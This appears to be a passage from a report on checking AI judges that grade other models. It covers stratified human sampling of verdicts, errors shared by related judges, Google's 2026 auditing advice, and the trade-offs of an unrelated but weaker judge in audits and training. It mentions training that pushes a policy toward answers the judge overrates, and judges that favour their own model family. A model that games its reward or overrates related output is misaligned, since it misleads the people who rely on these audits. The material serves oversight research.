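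The labeled sample also has to resemble the answers under evaluation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula that remains accurate when the sample has a different share of good answers. That formula would need more than 600 labels in this example, and it still assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Training can change those rates by moving the policy toward responses the judge overrates, so a developer should collect new human labels as the policy changes.

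### Which judgments people should check

If people can check only a few verdicts and review only the cases on which AI judges disagree, they will miss every error the judges share.

In Gun's study, the four models agreed on about 89% of reports. Of the reports in which all four found no loan condition, an estimated 5% did contain one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%), or about 1% under a narrower definition. AI models also did this checking, with Gun settling their disagreements, so they may have missed some conditions too. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, human reviewers overturned 10 of 100 randomly chosen verdicts on which two AI judges had agreed.

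Suppose three judges evaluate the same 10,000 items, agreeing on 8,500 and splitting on 1,500, and people have time to check 300 of the verdicts. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts and 40% of the split ones are wrong, there are 425 unanimous errors and 600 split ones. Checking only split verdicts would miss all 425 unanimous errors.

A better plan is to draw random samples from both the unanimous and the split verdicts, and record how likely each verdict was to be chosen. If people check 150 verdicts from each group, each error they find stands for about 57 errors among the unanimous verdicts, or 10 among the split ones. If they find 8 errors in the unanimous sample and 60 in the split sample, the estimated total is about 1,050 errors, or 10.5% of all verdicts. Without this weighting, the estimated error rate would be 23%.

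The overall estimate is most precise if people use about 215 of their 300 checks on the unanimous group, because that group is so large. Finding 8 errors in 150 checks there is compatible with anything from about 200 to 870 errors in the whole group. If the aim is to correct as many individual verdicts as possible, it is better to check the split cases, where each check is eight times as likely to find an error.

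Several other choices affect what the sample can reveal:

- Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend sampling separately according to whether the evaluated model belongs to the judge's family, and according to the quality being rated.
- Responses with unusually high scores deserve extra checks, because selection concentrates overrated work among them.
- Human raters should not see who wrote each text, since labels bias people too.
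- The developer should keep each person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining ratings into one label could make AI judges appear to match or beat people. With a fairer comparison, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

### What developers recommend and do

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing AI judges. Google recommends scoring the same output several times, measuring the judge's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, and using at least two different models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). It also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

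Of these steps, the comparison with experts is the most useful against favoritism. Repeated scoring reveals noise, but a judge that always overrates its own text would pass that test. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams monitor quality without immediate human review. Comparing models could reveal a problem in one of them, but not an error they share.

This advice is for other companies and doesn't describe how Google trains or audits its own models. In the 2026 documents described earlier, Anthropic and DeepSeek still rely heavily on related judges. The experts who read some of Anthropic's audit transcripts can provide better evidence of a judge's independence than Anthropic's label test, especially if they also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge rated harmless.

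### The cost of a weaker outside judge

The strongest available judge may be related to the model it reviews, so choosing an unrelated judge can mean accepting more mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show how a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. On the other 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, although B is the better model.

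For audits and training, however, the total number of mistakes is not all that matters. In the earlier example, the model's answers are faulty 20% of the time. The related judge is wrong on 20% of answers, and its errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the model's. The outside judge is wrong on 30%, but its errors are unrelated to those of the model or the related judge.

| Who decides | Faulty answers approved | Good answers rejected | All wrong verdicts |
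|---|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Outside judge | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 3% | 31% | 34% |

All figures are shares of all answers. For a leaderboard, the related judge might be the better choice because it makes fewer total errors, provided its bias doesn't change the ranking. In a safety audit, approving a fault can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so using the outside judge, or both judges together, could be worth the extra alarms people would have to investigate.

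In training, the policy learns from the difference in average reward between good and faulty answers. If an approved answer gets one point, that difference is 0.37 with the related judge and 0.40 with the outside judge. The outside judge would therefore push the policy slightly harder toward good answers, even though it is less accurate. But if the outside judge were wrong 40% of the time, its difference would fall to 0.20, and the related judge would train the policy better despite the errors they share.
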